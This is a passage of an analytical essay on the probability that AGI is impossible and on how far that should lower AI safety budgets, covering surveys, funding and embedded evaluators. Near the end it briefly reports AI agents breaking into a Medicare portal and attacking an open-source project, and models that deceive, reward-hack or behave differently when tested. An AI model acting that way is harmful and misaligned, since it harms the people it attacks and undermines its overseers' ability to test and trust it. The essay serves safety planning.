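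Evidence can also favour the sceptics. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that machines would still make mistakes on school problems if a particular argument that AGI is impossible was right, and a 60 per cent chance if it was wrong. Seeing those mistakes would raise a 5 per cent credence in the argument to about 7 per cent.

A planner can easily count the same evidence twice. One who chose the 0.2 for Penrose's first premise after reading about the Riemann hypothesis has probably already allowed for the proof and shouldn't update on it again. Several proofs from similar AI systems within a few weeks are also closer to one test than to several. Treating three of them as independent and dividing the odds by ten each time would reduce the odds a thousandfold, which is far too much.

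### The chance of a mistake in the reasoning

All these steps depend on the planner's own reasoning, which could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe how to allow for this. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster *if the calculation is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

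P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of the catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate.

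This has happened in a real safety assessment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was still tiny.

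An impossibility proof, if sound, puts the chance of AGI at exactly zero. Suppose a planner is 90 per cent sure that a proof is correct and thinks AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being possible if it isn't. The chance that AGI is possible is then 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 per cent. Even with that much confidence in the proof, 8 per cent is a large probability for something that could kill a great many people.

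The same calculation applies to rebuttals. Guerzhoy's reply to the Ingenia theorem is convincing, but a planner might be only 95 per cent sure that it is right. If the theorem has a 20 per cent chance of ruling out AGI when the reply is wrong, the planner should put the overall probability that it rules out AGI at about 1 per cent. Justifying a figure of one in a million would take an implausibly good record of judging such disputes.

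An estimate can reasonably be lower than the chance of an error in the reasoning behind it. The minimum is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the probability of the event if there is a flaw. In the report's example, the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, but the final estimate was only one in a million. Ord and colleagues note that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't estimate very small probabilities correctly.

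It is hard to measure how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a minimum for serious errors, since many flawed papers are never withdrawn. Arguments about whether minds are machines are probably much less reliable. Lucas's critics, for instance, still disagree about where his argument goes wrong.

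Independent rebuttals reduce the risk of wrongly rejecting an impossibility argument. Putnam and Benacerraf raised different objections to Lucas, whose argument can succeed only if both objections are mistaken. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken, independently of the other, the chance that both were mistaken would be 1 per cent. Denning's book came out in 2026, so critics have had little time to examine it or test each other's replies. A planner should therefore be less confident that Denning's argument fails than that Lucas's does, even if the case against each looks equally good.

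### A starting point that ignores what AI has achieved

Another approach starts from an overall probability instead of adding up arguments. Davidson (2021) did this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much time, labour and computing power have gone into the field and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do.

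The simplest model for such a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. After N failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(N + 2). With one attempt a year, 64 years of failure would make the chance 1/66 for the following year. But the rule also gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for a project as hard as AGI. Davidson therefore lowered the first year's chance to about 1/300, after considering how long other ambitious research projects had taken.

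He also gave AGI a 10 per cent chance of being impossible in his central estimate and a 20 per cent chance in his most conservative one. Sixty-four years without AGI were certain if it is impossible, but they also had a probability of 299/363, or about 82 per cent, if it is possible and the first year's chance was 1/300. Those years are therefore only weak evidence that AGI is impossible. By 2020, they would have raised a credence of 20 per cent to 23 per cent, and one of 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

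Davidson's 10 per cent is an informed guess based on intuition, and it leaves out all the evidence from AI systems themselves. If that evidence counted three to one against impossibility overall, a 12 per cent probability of impossibility would fall to about 4 per cent. This is close to the result of adding up the arguments, which is mildly reassuring, but both methods rely on similar intuitions.

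### What experts have said

Only a few polls have let experts answer that human-level AI will never exist. One was taken at AI@50, a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. Müller and Bostrom published some of its results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), alongside their own larger poll from 2012 and 2013. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni also polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2016 and received 80 replies.

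| Poll | What respondents had to date | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Machines able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% (50 of 123) |
| AI@50, 2006 | Enough understanding of the brain's basic operations to simulate human thought | 21% (19 of 89) |
| AI@50, 2006 | Enough understanding of the brain's architecture to simulate human thought | 14% (15 of 110) |
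| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 10% chance of machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person | 1.2% (2 of 170) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 50% chance of such machines | 4.1% (7 of 170) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A 90% chance of such machines | 16.5% (28 of 170) |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence, meaning an intellect that surpasses people in various fields | 25% of 80 |

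The 41 per cent at AI@50 depends heavily on the question's wording, so it is weaker support for impossibility than it looks. People at the same conference were much less likely to answer "never" when asked about understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* notes that "every other aspect of human intelligence" may have suggested consciousness to some respondents, and that many of them were probably college students. Etzioni's question set a higher bar than AGI, since someone could expect machines to match people but never surpass them.

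Müller and Bostrom's poll is the most useful because it gives some indication of how strongly people held their views. It asked when the chance that such machines exist would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Someone who answered "never" for 10 per cent was at least 90 per cent confident that the machines would never exist. Someone who answered "never" only for 90 per cent might have put the probability of that outcome no higher than 10 per cent. If everyone else gave a year, the group's average credence in "never" was between about 4 and 18 per cent.

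Even these answers need some caution. Of the 170 people, 72 had attended conferences devoted to artificial general intelligence, and they were more likely to believe in it. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, which had attracted more critics and had Dreyfus as one of its main speakers. Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly. About 18 per cent chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in an earlier question, but only about 4 per cent then answered "never" when asked when the chance of success would reach 50 per cent.

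The large surveys by AI Impacts do not provide a probability that AGI is impossible. The questionnaire for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks either how many years it will take for the chance of such machines to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, or what the chance is within 10, 20 and 40 years. It has no "never" option, so someone who thought such machines impossible could only enter a huge number of years, answer zero per cent or skip the question.

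AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the question in October 2023 and received replies from 2,778 researchers, 15 per cent of those it reached. Its staff fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that always rises towards 100 per cent, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average therefore can't show any probability that the machines will never exist, whatever the respondents believed.

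Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the full results of their survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. When other respondents were asked about every *occupation* instead, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so a gap of about 70 years suggests that wording affects the answers a great deal. Polls with a "never" option probably have the same problem.

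### Low numbers that measure something else

In a survey for AAAI (2025), 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Many sceptics took this as support for their view, but someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI within five years could have given the same answer.

The same report is optimistic about AGI in principle. Its chapter on AI systems with physical bodies finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance or beyond. The sample is also a reason for some caution. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports 475 respondents, two thirds of them from universities. They could choose which topics to answer questions about, so fewer may have answered the one on AGI.

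Low forecasts for a particular year are even easier to misread. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that transformative AGI has only a 0.4 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, but they say that AGI is possible, and even likely. By "transformative" they mean that machines do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, at large scale. Their ten factors include a 16 per cent chance that running such a machine will cost less than $25 an hour, a 46 per cent chance that industry will build enough chips and power stations, and a 70 per cent chance that no war will derail progress. High running costs, too few chips and power stations, or a war could delay AGI but could not make it impossible.

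Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, which leaves a 92 per cent chance that it won't arrive by then. Only a small part of that 92 per cent is the chance that AGI is impossible, and the rest is the chance that it comes later. A planner who took the whole 92 per cent as the chance that AGI is impossible would overestimate that chance roughly eightfold.

### Reasons for a higher figure

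Consciousness, which has no accepted theory, is the most obvious place for an unknown obstacle. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that consciousness requires living tissue and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that some intellectual task requires consciousness. There would then be a 3 per cent chance that a machine without living tissue could never be an AGI. That would add noticeably to the total, although part of it may already be counted in the reserve. A machine that included living tissue would also avoid the obstacle.

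The experts may also share a bias. People who think human-level AI is impossible have less reason to enter the field, go to its conferences or answer surveys about when it will succeed. People in the field work among colleagues whose careers and funding depend on progress. The AI Impacts surveys asked only people who had published at leading AI venues, who are experts on building AI but not necessarily on what minds are. Their agreement that AGI is possible is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among people with more varied backgrounds and interests.

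This is a good reason not to treat a poll result of 4 per cent as the final answer. But if researchers were simply repeating one another, a planner would expect outsiders to have found a decisive objection that insiders had ignored. Philosophers, logicians and psychologists have argued against the possibility of AGI for decades, and their best arguments have serious gaps, whatever AI researchers think of them. Bias among experts makes their confidence less informative, but it does not make these arguments any stronger.

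### Reasons for a lower figure

AGI is defined only by the tasks it can do, so most doubts about whether a machine would understand or feel anything are no reason to raise the probability that AGI is impossible. The brain shows that general intelligence can exist, which lowers that probability, although a note supporting Davidson's report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, concedes that non-biological general intelligence might still be impossible.

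The note also lists ambitious achievements in science and technology that took 78 years on average, such as going from powered flight to the Moon landing and from the first general-purpose computer to the internet. The author admits that the list includes only successes, so it can't show how often such projects fail. The list still weakens the argument that a goal must be impossible because researchers haven't reached it after 70 years.

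The polls are also out of date. In late 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought AI would probably need more than a decade for only a few of the listed tasks. One was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. About three years later, AI systems had played a large part in solving two of these problems. This does not prove that machines can learn everything else, but anyone who answered "never" before 2026 lacked some of the most relevant evidence, and fewer people would probably give that answer now.

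### A defensible range

A planner can reasonably put the probability that AGI is impossible in principle at between 1 and 10 per cent. The worked example gives no more than about 6 per cent, and Davidson's starting point gives about 4 per cent after a moderate allowance for recent progress.

At the low end, most of the probability that AGI is impossible comes from the reserve. If the planner halved the credence in every premise of the worked example, each argument would fall to 0.15 per cent and the four together to 0.6 per cent. Adding the 2 per cent reserve would bring the total to 2.6 per cent, so further reading about Gödel or quantum physics would hardly change it. To reach 1 per cent, the planner would also have to cut the reserve to about 0.4 per cent. The planner could defend that cut by arguing that any undiscovered obstacle would probably already have shown up as something machines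 can't do.

At the high end, the figure depends mainly on whether people could copy whatever gives the brain its abilities. Raising the third premise from 0.3 to 0.5 in all four arguments would take each to 2 per cent and the total, with the reserve, to 10 per cent. A figure well above 10 per cent would require at least one argument that is fairly likely to be sound. An argument with three premises at 0.5 each would give 12.5 per cent on its own, but no published argument has three disputed premises that are each as likely as not to be true.

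The definition of AGI could matter more than any of these credences. Someone who counts a machine as AGI only if it is conscious might reasonably put the probability that AGI is impossible at 30 per cent or more. Because that figure includes the chance that machines can't be conscious, a planner who used it in a safety budget would be treating unconscious machines as harmless.

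## Turning the probability into a safety budget

The right cut to the safety budget depends on the probability p that the argument against AGI is right and on its coverage c, the share of the danger that would disappear if it were. A planner who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AGI is impossible shouldn't automatically cut the budget by 5 per cent, because much of the danger may remain even if AGI is impossible.

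Let D be the danger if the argument is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. If the argument is right, which has probability p, the danger is (1 − c)D. The expected danger is therefore

(1 − p)D + p(1 − c)D = (1 − pc)D

If safety work removes the same fraction of whatever danger exists, its expected benefit is also multiplied by 1 − pc. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.6, the discount pc is 3 per cent. Searle's argument has zero coverage, so even someone certain that it is sound should apply no discount. Denning's argument may have negative coverage, in which case believing it is a reason to spend slightly more.

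When there are several arguments, the sum of their discounts is an upper limit on the total discount. In the worked example, after the proofs of 2026, Penrose's argument had a probability of 0.12 per cent, three others had 1.2 per cent each, and the reserve for unknown arguments was 2 per cent. Suppose the coverage is 0.1 for Penrose, 0.6 for Landgrebe and Smith, 0.4 for van Rooij and colleagues, zero for Denning and 0.6 for the reserve. The discounts then add up to about 2.4 per cent, less than half of the 5.7 per cent ceiling on the probability that AGI is impossible.

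### From a discount to a budget

Suppose that spending S on safety each year prevents harm worth

(1 − pc) × K × ln(1 + S/s)

where K is $20 billion and s is $1 billion. Both figures are invented. Without a discount, the first $1 billion prevents harm worth about $13.9 billion. The next $2 billion prevents the same amount again, and so do the $4 billion after that, so returns diminish steadily.

It makes sense to keep spending until one more dollar prevents only a dollar's worth of harm. An extra dollar prevents harm worth (1 − pc)K/(s + S), and setting this equal to 1 gives the best budget:

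S = (1 − pc)K − s

The best budget is $19 billion with no discount, $18.8 billion at pc = 0.01, $14 billion at 0.25 and $1 billion at 0.9. It is zero from 0.95 upwards, because the first dollar prevents $20 of harm before any discount and only $1 after a 95 per cent discount.

Some of this depends on the choice of a logarithmic curve. On a square-root curve, four times the spending prevents twice the harm. On a saturating curve, the harm prevented approaches a ceiling, and in this example each extra $5 billion closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap. The table scales all three curves to give the same budget when there is no discount.

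| Discount (pc) | Logarithmic curve | Square-root curve | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $19 billion | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| 0.01 | $18.8 billion | $18.6 billion | $18.9 billion |
| 0.1 | $17 billion | $15.4 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 0.25 | $14 billion | $10.7 billion | $17.6 billion |
| 0.9 | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 0.95 | Nothing | $0.05 billion | $4 billion |

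The logarithmic curve is the only one on which the budget falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a discount of 0.95. On the square-root curve it never reaches zero, because the first dollars are extremely effective. But if p is between 1 and 10 per cent and coverage is no more than 1, the discount is at most 10 per cent. A discount of 10 per cent reduces the budget by 3 to 19 per cent, depending on which of these curves applies. A planner who doesn't know the true curve can still conclude that doubts about whether AGI is possible justify at most a small cut.

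A foundation with $20 million a year can compare the discounted value of safety work with the value of its best alternative. It is too small to need to work out the best budget for the whole field. If safety work looked three times as valuable as the alternative before the discount, the foundation should fund it unless the discount exceeded two thirds. If the two looked almost equal, a discount of a few per cent could decide where the money should go.

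### Jones's model of a whole economy

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same reasoning to the United States. Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. After a period of T years, either everyone dies or everyone goes on to live out the rest of their lives. If N people each spend x, the chance of extinction is

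δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person should spend up to the point where another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival it could buy.

In the baseline case, the risk of extinction without any spending, δ₀, is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and the period lasts ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use in writing safety rules, and gives future generations no weight. The best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

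Changing one assumption at a time alters the budget considerably. It falls to 5.9 per cent of GDP if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2 per cent if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. It rises to 23.2 per cent if the starting risk is 2 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The average budget was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

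The discount for impossibility multiplies δ₀. Solving Jones's equation with the discount included gives these shares of GDP:

| Discount (pc) | Baseline risk | Half the baseline risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 15.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.1 | 14.7% | 7.2% |
| 0.25 | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |

The budget reaches zero at a discount of about 0.76 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. A small discount matters much more when the risk is already close to the level where spending stops being worthwhile. Otherwise, it matters much less than the assumptions about how effective the spending is.

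Planners should be careful with the percentages themselves, because the baseline result fails a simple check. At $10 million a life, lowering a person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. But with GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 per cent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of a life in years of consumption but the cost of spending in ten-year periods.

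Dividing the value of life by ten corrects this. The best budget is then zero at a starting risk of 1 per cent, and spending becomes worthwhile only above about 2.4 per cent. The figures in the table's two columns are still correct, but for starting risks of 10 and 5 per cent. Jones cites both percentages as median answers from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked AI researchers about existential risk in more than one way. If people count one future generation as large as the present one, the corrected budget at a 1 per cent risk rises from zero to about 4.9 per cent of GDP.

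### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts its total giving for 2026 at $2 billion, so this work would receive about half.

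Other funders are smaller. The *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, and that the running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund between $20 million and $40 million. Philanthropic spending in 2026 may therefore come to about $1.5 billion. The figure is rough because some of the money may go to other causes and funders may count some of the same grants. It excludes what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety work, which is much harder to establish.

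Much more money for AI safety may be coming. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that wealth from AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Stan observes that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much investors value those companies.

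Jones's curve isn't needed to check whether $1.5 billion a year is too much. Over ten years that is $15 billion, which at $10 million a life is worth spending if it saves 1,500 lives on average. The United States has about 340 million people, so safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by between four and five in a million. If that chance is 1 per cent, the work has to reduce it by about 1/2,300 of its value. If the chance is first cut by 10 per cent to allow for AGI being impossible, the required reduction is about 1/2,000.

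The discount makes almost no difference to that comparison. It is harder to know whether $15 billion of research and testing would achieve even so small a reduction, which nobody has measured. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Given the problem with the units, justifying that conclusion requires a risk of several per cent, some weight on future generations, or evidence that spending achieves more than the baseline assumes.

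### Applying the discount only once

The factor 1 − pc applies only to risk estimates that assume AGI is possible. Jones asks how much to spend "assuming A.I. will be developed", so a planner who adopts Jones's starting risk can reasonably apply the factor. Many other estimates already include the chance that AGI never arrives, so discounting them would count that chance twice.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25 per cent chance of being impossible and an AI catastrophe a 4 per cent chance if AGI is possible, so she puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent. For simplicity, let coverage be 1. A planner who gives impossibility only a 5 per cent chance should first undo her discount and then apply the smaller one: 3 per cent ÷ 0.75 × 0.95 = 3.8 per cent. Taking 5 per cent off her 3 per cent would give 2.85 per cent, which is lower than either person's estimate.

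Planners can ask a forecaster whether the estimate would rise if they learned for certain that AGI is possible. If it would, the estimate already includes a discount for the chance that AGI is impossible. Planners can't ask thousands of survey respondents, but they can check the wording of the survey question and, if it is unclear, calculate the budget with and without a further discount. With full coverage, a second discount lowers the factor only from 0.95 to about 0.90 if p is 5 per cent, but it would wrongly halve the estimated danger if p is 50 per cent.

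Doubts about timing can cause the same mistake. An estimate of the risk over the next ten years already accounts for the chance that AGI arrives later. A planner who then lowers that estimate because AGI is probably decades away has counted the delay twice.

### Whether a 1 per cent chance is enough

The philosopher Richard Chappell defends precautions without claiming that catastrophe is likely. He argues that nothing in principle prevents artificial superintelligence, and that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away. He concludes that there is at least a 1 per cent chance that within ten years people will build a technology they can't be confident of surviving. Chappell thinks this is enough to warrant urgent investigation and investment in precautions.

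Chappell's 1 per cent is the chance that a dangerous technology arrives, while Jones's is the chance that everyone dies. If the technology had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, Chappell's figure would imply a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction over the decade. Spending $1.5 billion a year would then have to remove about one part in 230 of that risk to be worthwhile for Americans alone. That is a much more demanding target, though perhaps still achievable, and it supports research and modest precautions better than it supports spending 1 per cent of GDP.

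Someone who believes AGI is impossible will reject Chappell's first premise, but a planner who gives impossibility a 10 per cent probability should lower Chappell's 1 per cent only to 0.9 per cent. Jones quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, who asks, "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" People who rely on AGI being impossible can answer that no such entities will ever exist, but if that has a 5 per cent chance of being true, they have no answer for the other 95 per cent. They will also be unprepared if they are wrong, whereas a planner who prepares unnecessarily loses only the money spent.

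Critics of Chappell have replied that the evidence is too weak to support even a 1 per cent figure. They argue that superintelligence will not arrive in most decades, so the starting probability for any particular decade should be far lower, and raising it requires evidence that current methods lead to superintelligence. One critic, an AI researcher, thinks they don't, because today's systems cannot work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. The same critic notes that people in the 1840s were already excited about what Babbage's planned Analytical Engine might do. Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers, and engineers did not build the first general-purpose electronic computer until a century later.

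Chappell answers that people in Lovelace's position should still have given rapid progress a small chance, even if they thought it about 99 per cent likely that they would soon meet an obstacle. He is right that a century of delay doesn't prove a 1 per cent forecast wrong. But, as another critic complains, such forecasts are also hard to test, because ten years without superintelligence would surprise neither someone who had said 2 per cent nor someone who had said 0.002 per cent. The mathematical results of late 2026, which came after this exchange, make it harder to maintain that current methods are irrelevant to superintelligence, though they don't show that it is near.

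Another objection is that AI safety is no longer neglected, now that companies, governments and universities all work on it. This matters because early money usually achieves more than later money. On the invented logarithmic curve, one more dollar prevents about $17 of harm when the field spends $168 million a year, the amount Coefficient Giving spent in 2024, and $10 of harm when the field spends $1 billion. That fall of about 40 per cent in two years is several times as large as any reasonable discount for impossibility, so the growth of the field is a better reason to spend less than impossibility arguments such as those based on Gödel's theorems.

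Some critics also doubt that safety work can make progress yet, since nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. There are several competing theories of how a mind could work, and safety methods designed for the wrong one might be useless or harmful. Spending a thousand times more on rule-based AI thirty years ago would have taught people little about today's systems. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, a $1 million grant fifteen years from now could achieve more than a much larger sum spent today.

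This is a serious argument for saving part of a budget, and it is strongest for planners who expect AGI to be distant and very different from current AI. It is a weaker argument against studying systems that already cause trouble, such as the agents that broke into the Medicare portal and attacked the open-source project, because researchers can observe those systems directly, whatever building AGI turns out to require.

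### When the objection from Pascal's mugging applies

Other critics compare safety spending to Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying. But if you always choose the option with the highest expected value, he can get your wallet by promising a large enough reward, even if you think the chance that he is honest is one in a trillion. Most people conclude that something has gone wrong when a tiny probability of a vast stake can determine every choice. Similarly, human extinction from AI would destroy a vast future, so even an absurdly small chance of it could seem to justify any safety budget.

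Whether the comparison is fair depends on how small the chance of extinction is. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent if AGI is possible and zero if it isn't. The table shows how the overall chance falls as confidence that AGI is impossible rises.

| Credence that AGI is impossible | Remaining chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in a million |

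A planner who ignores risks below one in a million would need to be 99.99 per cent sure that AGI is impossible before ignoring this one. None of the arguments justifies anywhere near that much confidence.

The Pascal objection also requires the case for spending to depend on the size of the stake, which here means counting people who don't exist yet. Suppose that spending $15 billion over ten years removes a thousandth of a 1 per cent risk. On average it saves 3,400 Americans, more than the 1,500 needed to justify the spending. It still saves enough Americans until the discount for the chance that AGI is impossible reaches about 56 per cent. If the lives of all 8 billion people in the world count equally, that threshold rises to about 98 per cent. Beyond it, the case depends on future people, so the Pascal objection begins to apply when a planner who counts everyone alive is about 98 per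 cent sure that AGI is impossible. The objection is much stronger at 99.99 per cent.

A more moderate version of the objection still applies at lower credences. In this example, the money has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. A programme of road barriers that saved the same number of lives on average would save some people almost every year, while the safety research would probably save nobody. Someone who cares about actually making a difference could reasonably prefer the barriers. That preference would count equally against the research even if we were certain AGI was possible, so it isn't a reason to give impossibility arguments more weight.

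The objection's effect is also limited by how much of the danger it covers. If an argument would remove 60 per cent of the danger, a planner who was completely certain of it would still face the other 40 per cent, which in the example is a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction.

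## Choosing safety work when AGI may be impossible

Two safety budgets of the same size can differ greatly in value if AGI turns out to be impossible. One might pay for securing computer networks, which is useful whatever machines can do, and the other for controlling a superintelligence that never arrives. A planner can compare kinds of work across three cases: AGI is possible, AGI is impossible but machines can still do catastrophic harm, or neither AGI nor catastrophic harm from machines is possible. The third case still includes some harm, since an agent has already broken into a government portal, but it assumes that machines never do much worse than that.

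| Kind of work | AGI possible | AGI impossible, dangerous systems possible | Neither possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for models and networks | Makes an AGI harder to steal and limits what it can break into | Prevents many break-ins by narrower systems | Still stops human criminals |
| Independent evaluation | Can reveal dangerous abilities or deception before release | Nearly as useful | Mostly wasted, apart from more reliable products |
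| Incident reporting | Gives early warning, but perhaps too late to stop a takeover | Very useful, because developers can learn from repeated accidents | Cheap, and of some use for ordinary faults |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) | Might expose hidden aims | Finds faults, such as a skin-cancer detector that relies on rulers | Some scientific and engineering value |
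| Research on superintelligence only | Might be decisive | Almost entirely wasted | Entirely wasted |
| Limits on capability growth | Buy time for other safety work | Buy time, but delay useful products | Delay useful products for nothing |
| Halt to frontier training (training of the most advanced models) | Prevents most new danger while it lasts, at a very high cost | Prevents some danger, but gives up large benefits | Gives up large benefits for nothing |

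### Evaluators inside the companies

In October this year, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners in large banks.

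OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors', according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

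This work would be useful even if AGI were impossible. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is too late, because the company may have been using it internally long before. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in wider access for evaluators, but an internal model was responsible for the Medicare breach, which supports Apollo's argument.

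Access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In OpenAI's scheme, the access itself is limited. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers the access of an employee, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

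Evaluation is also expensive. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see. A foundation can't match those sums, but it could pay some evaluators so that they don't depend on money from the companies they examine.

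### Limits and halts

The draft SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, combines light measures with potentially burdensome ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists incident reporting, safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

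An emergency power to halt models has few downsides if nobody ever needs to use it, whereas a permanent halt has serious downsides whether or not the danger is real. That makes the emergency power attractive to a planner who is unsure whether AGI is possible. But it works only if someone notices the danger in time, so it depends on evaluators and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues note that the power to halt models would start almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. Officials might therefore be able to stop a model before they had a good way of knowing when they should.

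Planners should also allow for the chance that a law never passes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with rules elsewhere up to June 2026, found that modest bills close to industry practice had become law while the most demanding ones had failed. A foundation that campaigns for a halt pays only for the campaign, but it should also consider the harm to everyone else. If the halted systems would never have become dangerous and would have sped up medical research, some patients would die because of the halt.

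### An example with two measures

Suppose measure A costs 1 unit and prevents 10 units of harm if AGI is possible and 3 if it isn't. Incident reporting might be like this. Measure B, perhaps a strict limit on training, costs 20 units and prevents 60 units of harm if AGI is possible and none if it isn't. If p is the probability that AGI is impossible, the expected net values are

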